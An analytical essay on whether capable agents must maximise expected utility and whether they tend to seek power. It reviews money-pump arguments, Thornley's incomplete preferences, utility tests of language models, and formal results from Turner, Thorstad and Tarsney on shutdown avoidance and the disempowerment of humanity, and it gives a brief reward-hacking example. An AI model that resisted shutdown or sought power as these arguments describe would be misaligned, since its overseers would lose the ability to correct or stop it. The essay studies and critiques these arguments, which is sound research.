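The usual way to defend an axiom is to describe what happens to an agent that breaks it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free switch to onion, and another back to mushroom. He now has the slice he started with and one penny less.

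The diner has followed a *dominated strategy*, which means that another available strategy was better in some respect he cares about and worse in none. A *money pump* is a series of trades that leads an agent into a dominated strategy.

Yudkowsky's example for independence comes from a well-known experiment. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that the utility of $1 million is more than 0.9 times that of $5 million, and the second implies that it is less than 0.9 times.

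To exploit these preferences, a trader sets a switch to "$1 million" and announces a coin toss. The player gets nothing if the coin lands heads, and whatever the switch shows if it lands tails, either a certain $1 million or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to move the switch to "$5 million". If the coin lands tails, he pays another penny to move it back. He ends up one or two pennies worse off than if he had left the switch alone. However, this works only on a player who doesn't look ahead, because someone who foresees paying to move the switch back has no reason to pay the first penny.

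### Waste without a trickster

Few agents will meet a trader who knows their preferences and offers swaps that exploit them, so Yudkowsky also gives an example in which an agent wastes resources without such a trader. A hospital administrator called Robert has a fixed budget, wants to save as many lives as possible, and does not care about money for its own sake. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he saves two fewer lives and spends $900,000 more than if he had done the reverse.

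Robert avoids this kind of waste only if his choices fit a single price for a life. He might, for example, accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, unless it exceeds his remaining budget, and reject every option that costs more. If he values some lives more than others, his choices must still fit fixed rates of exchange between them. Otherwise he could save more people in one group, without losing anybody in another, by moving money around.

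The physicist and AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a general claim of this kind in 2007, in a paper on self-improving AI. He described his version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a reference page, credits him with the example of a traveller whose preferences among three cities form a circle and who therefore spends a fortune on taxis. The full argument has two premises:

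1. An agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies.

It follows that sufficiently advanced agents can be described as maximising expected utility.

Yudkowsky adds two qualifications. First, perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a very capable machine may make some circular choices. He replies that it will still look coherent to people who cannot see its mistakes. Second, he has proved nothing about Robert's thoughts. Robert may find it taboo to put a price on a life and adjust his list until he can't see how to save anybody else. The conclusion is therefore about expected utility in the as-if sense.

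### Any behaviour maximises something

The as-if sense is easy to satisfy if there are no limits on what an agent may value. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah gives a construction that works for every policy. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it takes the action its policy specifies for the history so far, and 0 otherwise, so following the policy maximises utility. A robot that twitches on the floor is an expected-utility maximiser by this standard, because each twitch its policy specifies gets a utility of 1.

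If utilities can depend on whole histories, the argument's conclusion holds for any behaviour, so it can't be used to predict what an agent will do. The diner with circular preferences might have wanted the particular sequence of slices they got. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited the traveller, who wanted to visit Paris and come back.

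One remedy is to make utilities depend only on the state of the world at a single moment, but this excludes some ordinary goals. A security robot might have to check every door once an hour, and the state of the building at dawn may not show whether it did.

Shah has suggested a milder remedy, which is to assume that there is some resource the agent does not value for its own sake. In Robert's case, that resource is money. If he could save the same people for less, he has wasted money by his own standards, and we can tell this without knowing how he values different lives. This assumption gives the argument content, but no theorem guarantees that it holds, so somebody has to argue that a particular agent treats money, time or computing power in this way.

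*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to Shah, proposes judging whether a system is goal-directed by whether describing its goal is shorter than listing its behaviour. For a chess program, "it tries to win" is much shorter than a list of its replies to every position. The twitching robot's utility function has to list every twitch, so it is no shorter than a list of the robot's behaviour.

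A defender can also appeal to training. Developers often reward agents for their results, and a policy that goes in circles gets worse results. This is a sensible reason to expect agents to go in circles less often, but it depends mostly on a fact about training. The theorems would add only that an agent that brings about results effectively will rank them consistently.

### A theorem about final outcomes

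John Wentworth and David Lorell tried to show in 2024 that coherence rules out some behaviour when an agent cares about the distant future. *A simple toy coherence theorem* concerns an agent that sees the full state of a deterministic world. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and its goal depends only on the final state. The theorem shows that some policies cannot be optimal for any such goal, except the trivial one that values all final states equally.

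Suppose a robot can go from any room to any other but always stays where it is. If it starts in the workshop, it stays there when it could have gone to the canteen, which is optimal only if the workshop is at least as good as the canteen. If it starts in the canteen, it stays there too, so the canteen must also be at least as good as the workshop. The same is true of every pair of rooms, so always staying put is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good. More generally, the excluded policies are those whose inconsistent choices connect all the final states in this way.

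This result doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the robot. Wentworth and Lorell also explain how to extend it to near-optimal policies. If the robot never loses more than 0.05 by staying put, no room can be more than 0.05 better than another. So a robot that always stays put can be near-optimal only for goals where the choice of room matters little.

How much the theorem excludes depends on whether two outcomes can be equally good. Suppose there are three rooms and the robot has one move left. A policy picks a destination for each starting room, so there are 3³ = 27 policies. If ties are allowed, 21 of them are optimal for some goal that ranks at least one room above another. If no two rooms can be equally good, only three policies remain, each of which sends the robot to a single room wherever it starts. With ten rooms, the theorem excludes about 0.04 per cent of the ten billion policies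 if ties are allowed, and all but ten if they are not.

The proof fails if the agent can't see the full state, and it does not derive any probabilities. It also assumes that only the final state matters, because with rewards along the way any policy can again be optimal. As an argument about capable agents, it is close to circular. An agent that is near-optimal for a goal about final states will choose consistently with such a goal, but the theorem does not show that a capable agent must have one. The theorem is useful because it shows that once we specify what an agent is supposed to care about, some behaviour counts against the claim that it is a maximiser.

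### Theorems that start from the axioms

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to the first premise of the coherence argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* he examines the results that others had cited to support the premise and finds that none of them proves it.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences that satisfy four axioms fit expected utility | Any link to dominated strategies |
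| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose betting odds break the rules of probability can suffer a certain loss | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Preferences and losses |
| Complete class theorem | Strategies that are not dominated maximise expected utility for some probabilities | A reason why preferences must be complete and transitive |

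The complete class theorem comes closest, and Yudkowsky regards it as the real argument. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether a machine has a blown fuse or a leak. Changing the fuse first always works if the fuse is blown, and works 20 per cent of the time if there is a leak. Treating the leak first always works if there is a leak, and works 20 per cent of the time if the fuse is blown. In either case, a careful inspection succeeds 70 per cent of the time and a careless one 50 per cent, so the careless inspection is dominated. Each of the other strategies is best for some probability of a blown fuse, and the careful inspection is best when that probability is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent.

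An observer fits these probabilities to the robot's choice, and they may be unrelated to how often fuses really blow, whereas Richens and colleagues' theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities. The coherence theorem also assumes that the robot can rank all the possible results. Thornley objects mainly to this assumption, which is called completeness.

### Choices between things that are hard to compare

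Suppose somebody must choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical pots of money would. But many people would still have no preference. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules it out. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, note that such preferences are very common in ordinary life, and argue for revising decision theory so that it gives useful advice to people who have them.

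There is a money pump for these preferences too. The owner of an egg and a dollar swaps them for the album, since she does not prefer what she has to the album. She then swaps the album for the egg alone, which also goes against none of her preferences. She has lost a dollar, but her preferences did not require her to make the second swap.

Thornley points out that she can avoid all pumps of this kind if she never chooses something worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she won't accept the egg alone.

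Thornley proves that the rule never forces her to choose an option she likes less than another available one, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule would force her to take the worse option only if B were worse than A, which would exclude B, and C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, because her preferences are transitive. She would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A, and would have kept A.

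An agent that follows this rule wastes nothing in these trades, but its preferences are incomplete, so it cannot be described as maximising expected utility. Such an agent is a counterexample to the first premise. It also weakens the case for the other axioms, because the most careful money-pump arguments for them, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness.

In the discussion of the post, Shah offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds, and no series of switches that ends where it began can extract money from it. If the agent would pay to move from world A to world B, and from B to C, it must demand money to move from C back to A. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles and does not show that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah acknowledged that an agent with a price for every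 switch already has complete preferences. They agreed that *if* an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it must either be describable as an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to follow dominated strategies. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error by leaving out the condition.

### Agents that act like committees

Thornley's rule requires memory, because someone holding the album has to know whether she gave up a dollar to get it. Wentworth had earlier observed that the usual coherence theorems implicitly assume that an agent has no internal state. Humans and many trained systems do have internal state.

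*Why Subagents?* proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences can act like a committee whose members each have their own utility function. The committee makes a swap only if no member objects, so it often keeps what it has. The main example is a financial market. As *Why Not Subagents?* summarises it, a market of traders who each maximise utility cannot be exploited, but the market as a whole does not maximise any utility function because its choices depend on the path it has taken.

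*Why Not Subagents?* reconsiders that conclusion, because members of a committee can gain by committing themselves in advance. Suppose one member of a repair robot's committee cares about speed and another about safety. Compared with the current plan, plan X is worth +3 to the first member and −1 to the second, while plan Y is worth −1 to the first and +3 to the second. Each member would veto the plan that makes them worse off. But if the two plans are equally likely to come up, accepting whichever one appears gives each member an average of +1, while refusing both gives them 0. The members would therefore agree in advance to accept both plans, as would a single agent that maximised the sum of their values.

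The loss in this example comes from judging each offer separately. The committee can avoid it by comparing whole plans in advance, without settling how much speed is worth how much safety. If no other plan or random mixture of plans would be better for one member and at least as good for the other, the chosen plan maximises some weighted sum of the two members' values. The committee will therefore look like a utility maximiser within any one set of choices it can foresee. But it may use different weights when it next faces an unexpected set of choices, and then a single utility function may not fit both sets.

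### A pressure towards coherence

A counterexample can refute the claim that capable agents must maximise expected utility without showing that most advanced agents will resemble it. Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, argues that coherence matters because it changes how likely different behaviours are, even if it does not rule any out completely.

Her reply to Shah depends on what is going on inside the agent. She compares two couples in parked cars, one enjoying the rest and the other arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple will probably drive off once the argument is over. Similarly, an observer may be able to invent a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour even though the agent's real preferences conflict. That conflict gives the agent, or whoever built it, a reason to change something.

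Another of her examples is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership provided. If the assistant wants to save its owner money, they both have a reason to stop it from making trades like these, although we could also explain its choices by supposing that it loves accepting offers.

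Grace identifies three sources of this pressure: agents may correct themselves, designers may correct them, and coherent agents may beat incoherent ones in competition. She guesses that the usual result is an agent much like the original but less wasteful. For example, an agent that trades red balls for blue ones at inconsistent rates is more likely to settle on a fixed rate than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. If so, the pressure would usually make agents better at pursuing goals, and so at least slightly more dangerous.

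This is a claim about what is probable, and Grace says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans still make the inconsistent choices about the $1 million and the $5 million after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that treating people or other animals as expected-utility maximisers doesn't predict their behaviour well, and that many values influence them, depending on the context. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the pressure applies only to agents with preferences that their own choices might frustrate.

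### How much waste selection allows

The pressure to be coherent depends on how much an inconsistency costs. Suppose an agent has circular preferences and pays 1 per cent of its remaining money for each swap. One round of three swaps costs 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent of the money it started with. Ten rounds cost 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent.

If success is proportional to the money left at the end, we can work out how often this could happen to an agent with a given average regret.

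| Rounds in an affected task | Loss in that task | Most tasks affected at regret 0.05 | Most tasks affected at regret 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | all | 34% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 85% | 17% |
| 10 | 26.0% | 19% | 3.8% |

An agent with a regret of 0.05 could trade round the cycle once in every task, so a selection process that allows this much regret need not remove the circular preference. It does have to prevent the agent from going round ten times in most tasks. The agent might avoid that just by recognising an option it has already held and refusing to trade again, which would let it keep the circular preference and lose little. If the three options never appear together in training, the preference does not reduce performance, so selection does not act on it.

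The near-optimal version of the claim also requires a measure of how close an agent's choices are to those of a maximiser. Economists have had one since 1973, when Sydney Afriat proposed an efficiency index for shoppers. It assumes that someone who buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper prefers the one they bought.

Suppose a robot spends £10 a day on fuses and seals, and more of either is always useful.

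- On Monday fuses cost £2 and seals £1, and it buys four fuses and two seals.
- On Tuesday fuses cost £1.50 and seals £1.75, and it buys two fuses and four seals.

Tuesday's basket would have cost only £8 on Monday, so the robot seems to prefer Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would have cost only £9.50 on Tuesday, so it seems to prefer Tuesday's.

Afriat's index measures how much waste we have to overlook to remove the contradiction. If we allow the robot to miss savings of up to 5 per cent, Tuesday's choice no longer reveals a preference, so the contradiction disappears and a utility function fits both choices. The index is therefore 0.95. The *money pump index*, which Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced in 2011, measures what a trader could extract from the cycle. Here that is £2 on Monday and 50p on Tuesday, or 12.5 per cent of the £20 spent.

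Afriat's result supports the coherence argument for imperfect agents, since a small enough loss implies that some utility function nearly fits the agent's choices. It avoids Shah's objection by fixing the goods in advance and assuming that more is better. However, it covers only choices made within a budget, so an agent could have an index of 1 for buying spare parts and still be very inconsistent about which machines to repair.

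Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed similar measures for probabilities, based on the certain loss that an agent's odds allow relative to the size of the bets. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody believes that a coin has a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails. They would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads and 70p for one that pays £1 on tails. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they always lose 30p, or 23 per cent of the £1.30 at risk.

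The philosopher Julia Staffel has studied how far such beliefs are from coherent ones, and whether getting closer is an improvement. In this example the nearest coherent beliefs, by ordinary distance, are 45 and 55 per cent. Adopting them removes the certain loss and improves accuracy however the coin lands. The sum of the squared errors falls from 0.65 to 0.605 for heads and from 0.45 to 0.405 for tails. Partial moves in the same direction also help, so imperfect agents can gain from becoming less incoherent even if they never become fully coherent.

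### Testing language models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested language models for this kind of structure in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money, and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer. They fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the answers. The fitted utilities predicted choices better in more capable models. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes. Random answers would have produced cycles in 25 per cent, since two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three outcomes are cycles.

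The models' preferences between lotteries also came closer to expected utility as capability increased. In a test with less constrained decisions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

These results are evidence against the view that language models answer such questions haphazardly. But a lack of cycles is a weak test of whether a system has goals, because a program that always picks the longer description would never produce a cycle. The expected-utility and decision tests are more demanding, though they too rely mainly on what models write when nothing is at stake.

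Requiring a choice also hides preferential gaps. A model that has no preference between two outcomes must still name one, and the fitted utilities treat a roughly even split as indifference. Thornley's test would be more informative. If a model is evenly split between two outcomes, researchers could add a small benefit to one and see whether the split changes. If the split stays even after several such additions to either outcome, the model's preferences look incomplete.

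The wording of the questions also matters. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the cultural preferences language models appeared to express changed greatly with the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues reduced one source of this problem by presenting each pair of options in both orders, but averaging over the orders can make the answers look more consistent than the individual answers are.

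Alexander Hägele and colleagues measured coherence differently in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same tasks many times and defined incoherence as the share of their error that varied between attempts rather than recurring every time. Models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on the hardest tasks they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less.

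The two sets of results are compatible. A model can rank outcomes consistently on average and still make different mistakes each time it attempts a long task. This variation is a problem for the coherence argument because its premise concerns waste in what agents do. An agent that pursues one plan in the morning and an incompatible one in the afternoon wastes effort, even if it answers a questionnaire consistently. Neither paper measured how much a model loses through its inconsistencies, and the size of that loss determines whether selection would remove them.

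### The claim that survives

A defensible version of the coherence argument covers agents that can put a price on every exchange among a fixed list of goods, want more of each good, and do not value the money they spend for its own sake. If no inconsistency in such an agent's purchases wastes more than a small share of its budget, some utility function fits those purchases to within about the same share. This is a necessity claim that holds even for imperfect agents. Whether a particular AI system meets these conditions is an empirical question, and Thornley's example shows that a system can avoid dominated strategies without meeting them.

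The utility function is present in the as-if sense. With enough choices, it can also be present in the informational sense, as when we found the robot's utility for reporting a fault by varying the odds of a repair. If the agent faces fewer choices, an observer may recover only a range of values. For example, if Robert accepts everything below $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000, and never sees an option in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his behaviour equally well.

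None of this means the agent contains a utility function as part of its mechanism. Robert can reach his final list by swapping one item for another until no swap saves more lives, without calculating a price. If a machine worked this way, engineers who searched it would find the list and the procedure for improving it, but no stored value of a life.

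## Instrumental convergence: must capable agents seek power?

An agent that maximises expected utility could value almost anything, so the coherence argument alone gives no reason to expect it to seek power. The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to supply that reason. In its best-known statement, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some achievements would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual examples are surviving, acquiring resources, keeping one's goals unchanged, and gaining information and intelligence. Most of these increase an agent's power, understood broadly as its ability to affect what happens.

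### Three claims in one thesis

Bostrom uses "so" to connect two claims that need separate arguments. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes them and adds a third claim that arguments about catastrophe require.

- *Goal realisation*: power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: many agents will pursue power.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

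The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents can care about several things. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The third claim doesn't follow from the second either. Someone who wants a monthly salary is pursuing a mild form of power, but very few people want to rule the world.

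Some supporters of the argument also treat these as separate steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so an AI system with a problematic objective will by default have an incentive to seek power. He also accepts that training systems not to seek power in unintended ways may not be very hard. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defends three claims in turn: many goals reward power-seeking, training would reinforce such goals, and misaligned systems could gain control of key levers of power.

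One informal argument for the third claim is that developers will fail to give systems the goals they intended. Thorstad agrees that some failures are likely. For example, an agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. But a system that values green tea slightly too much is also misaligned without threatening anyone. The argument works only if the errors are large enough that a system would accept human disempowerment to achieve its goal.

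Thorstad doubts that capable language models will make such errors. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it said no, for sensible moral reasons. This shows the model could recognise the problem, but its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do if it were running the research.

### Power as average achievable value

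Formal work has concentrated on the first claim. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states, and a *reward function* gives each state a number. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state s is

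POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

where V*(s) is the most total reward that any policy can obtain from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the one reward the agent cannot influence. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose the rewards of different states are independent, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and γ is very close to 1. A robot that is permanently off stays in one state, whose reward is 0.5 on average, so its power is 0.5. A robot that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. A robot that can choose from ten states has a power of 10/11, or about 0.91.

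These figures depend on which reward functions we average over. If we consider only a reward function that rewards the robot for being off, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for comparisons that hold under any starting assumptions about rewards.

### Counting rearranged goals

Suppose the robot can end up off, in the workshop or in the canteen, and the rewards for these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Being off gets the 10 in two of them, and in the other four the robot does better by staying on. The same holds for any three different numbers.

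The six assignments form an *orbit*. Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements satisfy it strictly as satisfy its reverse. This definition allows a tie, although a further condition rules that out when one set of options is strictly larger.

One set of options *contains a copy* of another if swapping the names of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. A two-room wing of the building contains a copy of a one-room wing, as long as the robot can move around each wing in a similar way. Whenever a reward function favours the smaller wing, swapping the rewards of the matched rooms gives one that favours the larger wing. The larger wing therefore has at least as much power for most reward functions.

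Going to the larger wing is also optimal for most reward functions, but only under extra conditions. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one route leads to a junction with access to three lasting outcomes, and another leads directly to two of those three. The junction has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

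Their result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, such an agent does best by not staying for ever in any given state if it has others to choose from. This applies as much to a spot in the middle of the canteen as to being off. But the robot can leave the canteen after a visit, whereas it cannot leave the off state, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

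The proof covers optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments where reward depends on the state. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal, and they do not claim to have proved that advanced AI will seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The theorem contains a claim of necessity. If staying on is strictly better than shutdown for some goal, every optimal policy for that goal avoids shutdown. Under the theorem, such goals form a majority in each orbit. But this is a majority of possible goals, and nobody has shown that developers will build systems with each of those goals equally often. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some members of an orbit may be much more likely than others.

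### Shutdown when the agent is only near-optimal

Suppose the robot can reach ten lasting outcomes if it stays on and one if it shuts down, again with independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each of the eleven outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best for 1/11 of reward functions, or about 9 per cent.

Now let the robot settle for any outcome within ε of the best. If shutdown has a reward of s, it qualifies when all ten alternatives are below s + ε. This has probability (s + ε)¹⁰, or 1 once s + ε exceeds 1. Averaging over s gives the share of reward functions for which shutdown is good enough:

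ε + (1 − ε¹¹)/11

This is about 19 per cent for ε = 0.1 and 29 per cent for ε = 0.2. We can work out how often staying on is good enough in the same way, and so divide the reward functions into three groups.

| Shortfall allowed (ε) | Only staying on is good enough | Either is good enough | Only shutdown is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 16% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
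| 0.4 | 51% | 49% | less than 0.1% |

Adding more outcomes does not remove the middle group. With a million lasting outcomes, shutdown would almost never be the best outcome, but it would still be within 0.1 of the best for about 10 per cent of reward functions, because any reward above 0.9 is that close.

If we use normalised regret instead, shutdown qualifies when it is worth at least 1 − δ times as much as the best alternative. This is true for a share 1/11 + 10δ/11 of reward functions, or 18 per cent when δ is 0.1 and 27 per cent when δ is 0.2.

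A robot may also act at random, so that it ends up off only some of the time. If the best outcome is worth 0.9 and shutdown is worth 0.3, each shutdown falls 0.6 short of the best. A robot that falls short by at most 0.1 on average can therefore end up off at most one time in six.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that if one action leads to strictly more power than another and is strictly more likely to be optimal, both advantages remain when policies may fall short of optimal by some small enough amount. The theorem doesn't give the size of this shortfall. If the permitted shortfall is as large as the whole range of rewards, every policy counts as near-optimal, and the comparison no longer distinguishes the two actions.

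At ε = 0.1, staying on is near-optimal for 97 per cent of reward functions in the example and shutting down is near-optimal for 19 per cent, so staying on keeps a large advantage. However, Turner warns that his result concerns only whether near-optimal policies that seek power *exist*. An agent might follow a different near-optimal policy because of how it breaks ties. For instance, engineers could build a robot that shuts down whenever doing so is within 0.1 of optimal. This robot would always act near-optimally, and it would shut down for all 19 per cent.

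### Dreamland and other objections

Thorstad first objects that the theorem supports, at most, the claim that an agent already bent on disempowering humanity would resist shutdown, and gives no reason to think that many agents will be bent on this. Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's ability to achieve whatever goals it has, so even an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them.

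Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources would help to close this gap, but it needs an argument that keeping options open leads to taking control. Thorstad cites another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to favour choices that preserve their options. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might remove options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent that tends to preserve its options need not try to make them as secure as possible.

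In Thorstad's next objection, engineers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network. If Dreamland has 100 states and the world outside offers ten lasting outcomes, then with independent rewards Dreamland contains the best outcome for 100/110, or about 91 per cent, of reward functions. By the same reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, and developers would have an easy way to keep them harmless.

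The natural reply is that no sensible agent cares whether it has counted 1,000 sheep or 1,001. If all of Dreamland's states have the same reward, they count as one outcome, and Dreamland is best for only 9 per cent of reward functions. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but thinks that accepting it means abandoning the counting argument, because the number of states no longer determines what agents prefer.

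A defender could instead count only the differences that goals are likely to concern, such as whether a machine works or a patient recovers. The outside world probably has many more of these than Dreamland does. This view is reasonable, but it adds a premise about what agents will value. With ten outcomes outside and 100 inside, the mathematical result is the same whether or not the differences between them matter to anybody.

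Thorstad's third objection is that rearranging an agent's goal tells us little about the agent. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a value function that favours robbery, but he could not easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, if a capable system learns its values from reasonably good training, most rearrangements of its goal may be very unlikely outcomes of that training.

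This objection means that the count can't be used as a forecast. Someone who knew nothing about an agent's goals could reasonably treat all rearrangements as equally likely, but developers know more than that because they choose the training data and the rewards. The objection doesn't show that power-seeking goals are rare, though. Finding out how common they are requires evidence about what training produces.

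### Tarsney's three degrees of convergence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) aims to defend the "kernel of truth" in the thesis without Turner and colleagues' assumptions about rewards that build up over time. His agents maximise expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. The previous section discusses whether capable agents must maximise expected utility, and Tarsney doubts the arguments that they must.

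He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, subject to three conditions. The draw treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utility functions, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. A way of ranking positions is then

- *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one;
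- *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position;
- *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

Each has to hold for every random draw that meets the three conditions.

Tarsney defines power by the lotteries over outcomes an agent can bring about, and considers four ways position A can give more power than position B.

| Definition | A gives more power than B if | Strongest convergence |
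|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Strict |
| Interiority | A extends the range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling outcomes | Strict |

For an example of interiority, suppose there are three possible outcomes. With a small battery, the robot can pick one outcome and bring it about with probability 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. With a large battery, the figures are 0.8 and 0.1. The large battery increases the robot's expected utility by

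0.2 × (utility of the best outcome − average utility of the other two)

which is positive unless the robot is indifferent between all three. Every other expected-utility maximiser therefore chooses the large battery. Some would take risks to get it. If the utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, the small battery is worth 0.7 and the large one 0.85, so the robot would accept up to an 18 per cent chance of the worst outcome to get the large battery.

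Relabelling weakens the result because extra options may be useless. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes, where going up gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one that prefers the second goes down. The two preferences are equally likely, so going down is no more likely than going up, despite the extra lottery.

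Survival fits the inclusion definition, assuming a living agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information fits at least the weak form, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. All-purpose resources such as money and energy fit interiority to the extent that they help with every possible aim. Tarsney takes these three cases as partial support for Bostrom's examples.

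Tarsney quotes a difficulty that Gallow raised for any argument of this kind. If "power" means being able to pursue one's own ends at no cost, it is obviously useful, and a proof of this is uninteresting. Tarsney's definitions avoid the simplest version of this problem because they don't refer to the agent's own ends. But he accepts that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, since almost every action closes off some possibilities.

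He also proves that nobody can rank all positions by power in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can eliminate an outcome of its choice, and the other three become equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

- An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 gets 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second.
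- An agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 gets 1/3 from the first position and 1/2 from the second.

So an agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about something rare. We can't tell which position a random agent will prefer without knowing more about its likely goals.

The prediction is stronger for agents that could get *absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could be in a better position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices.

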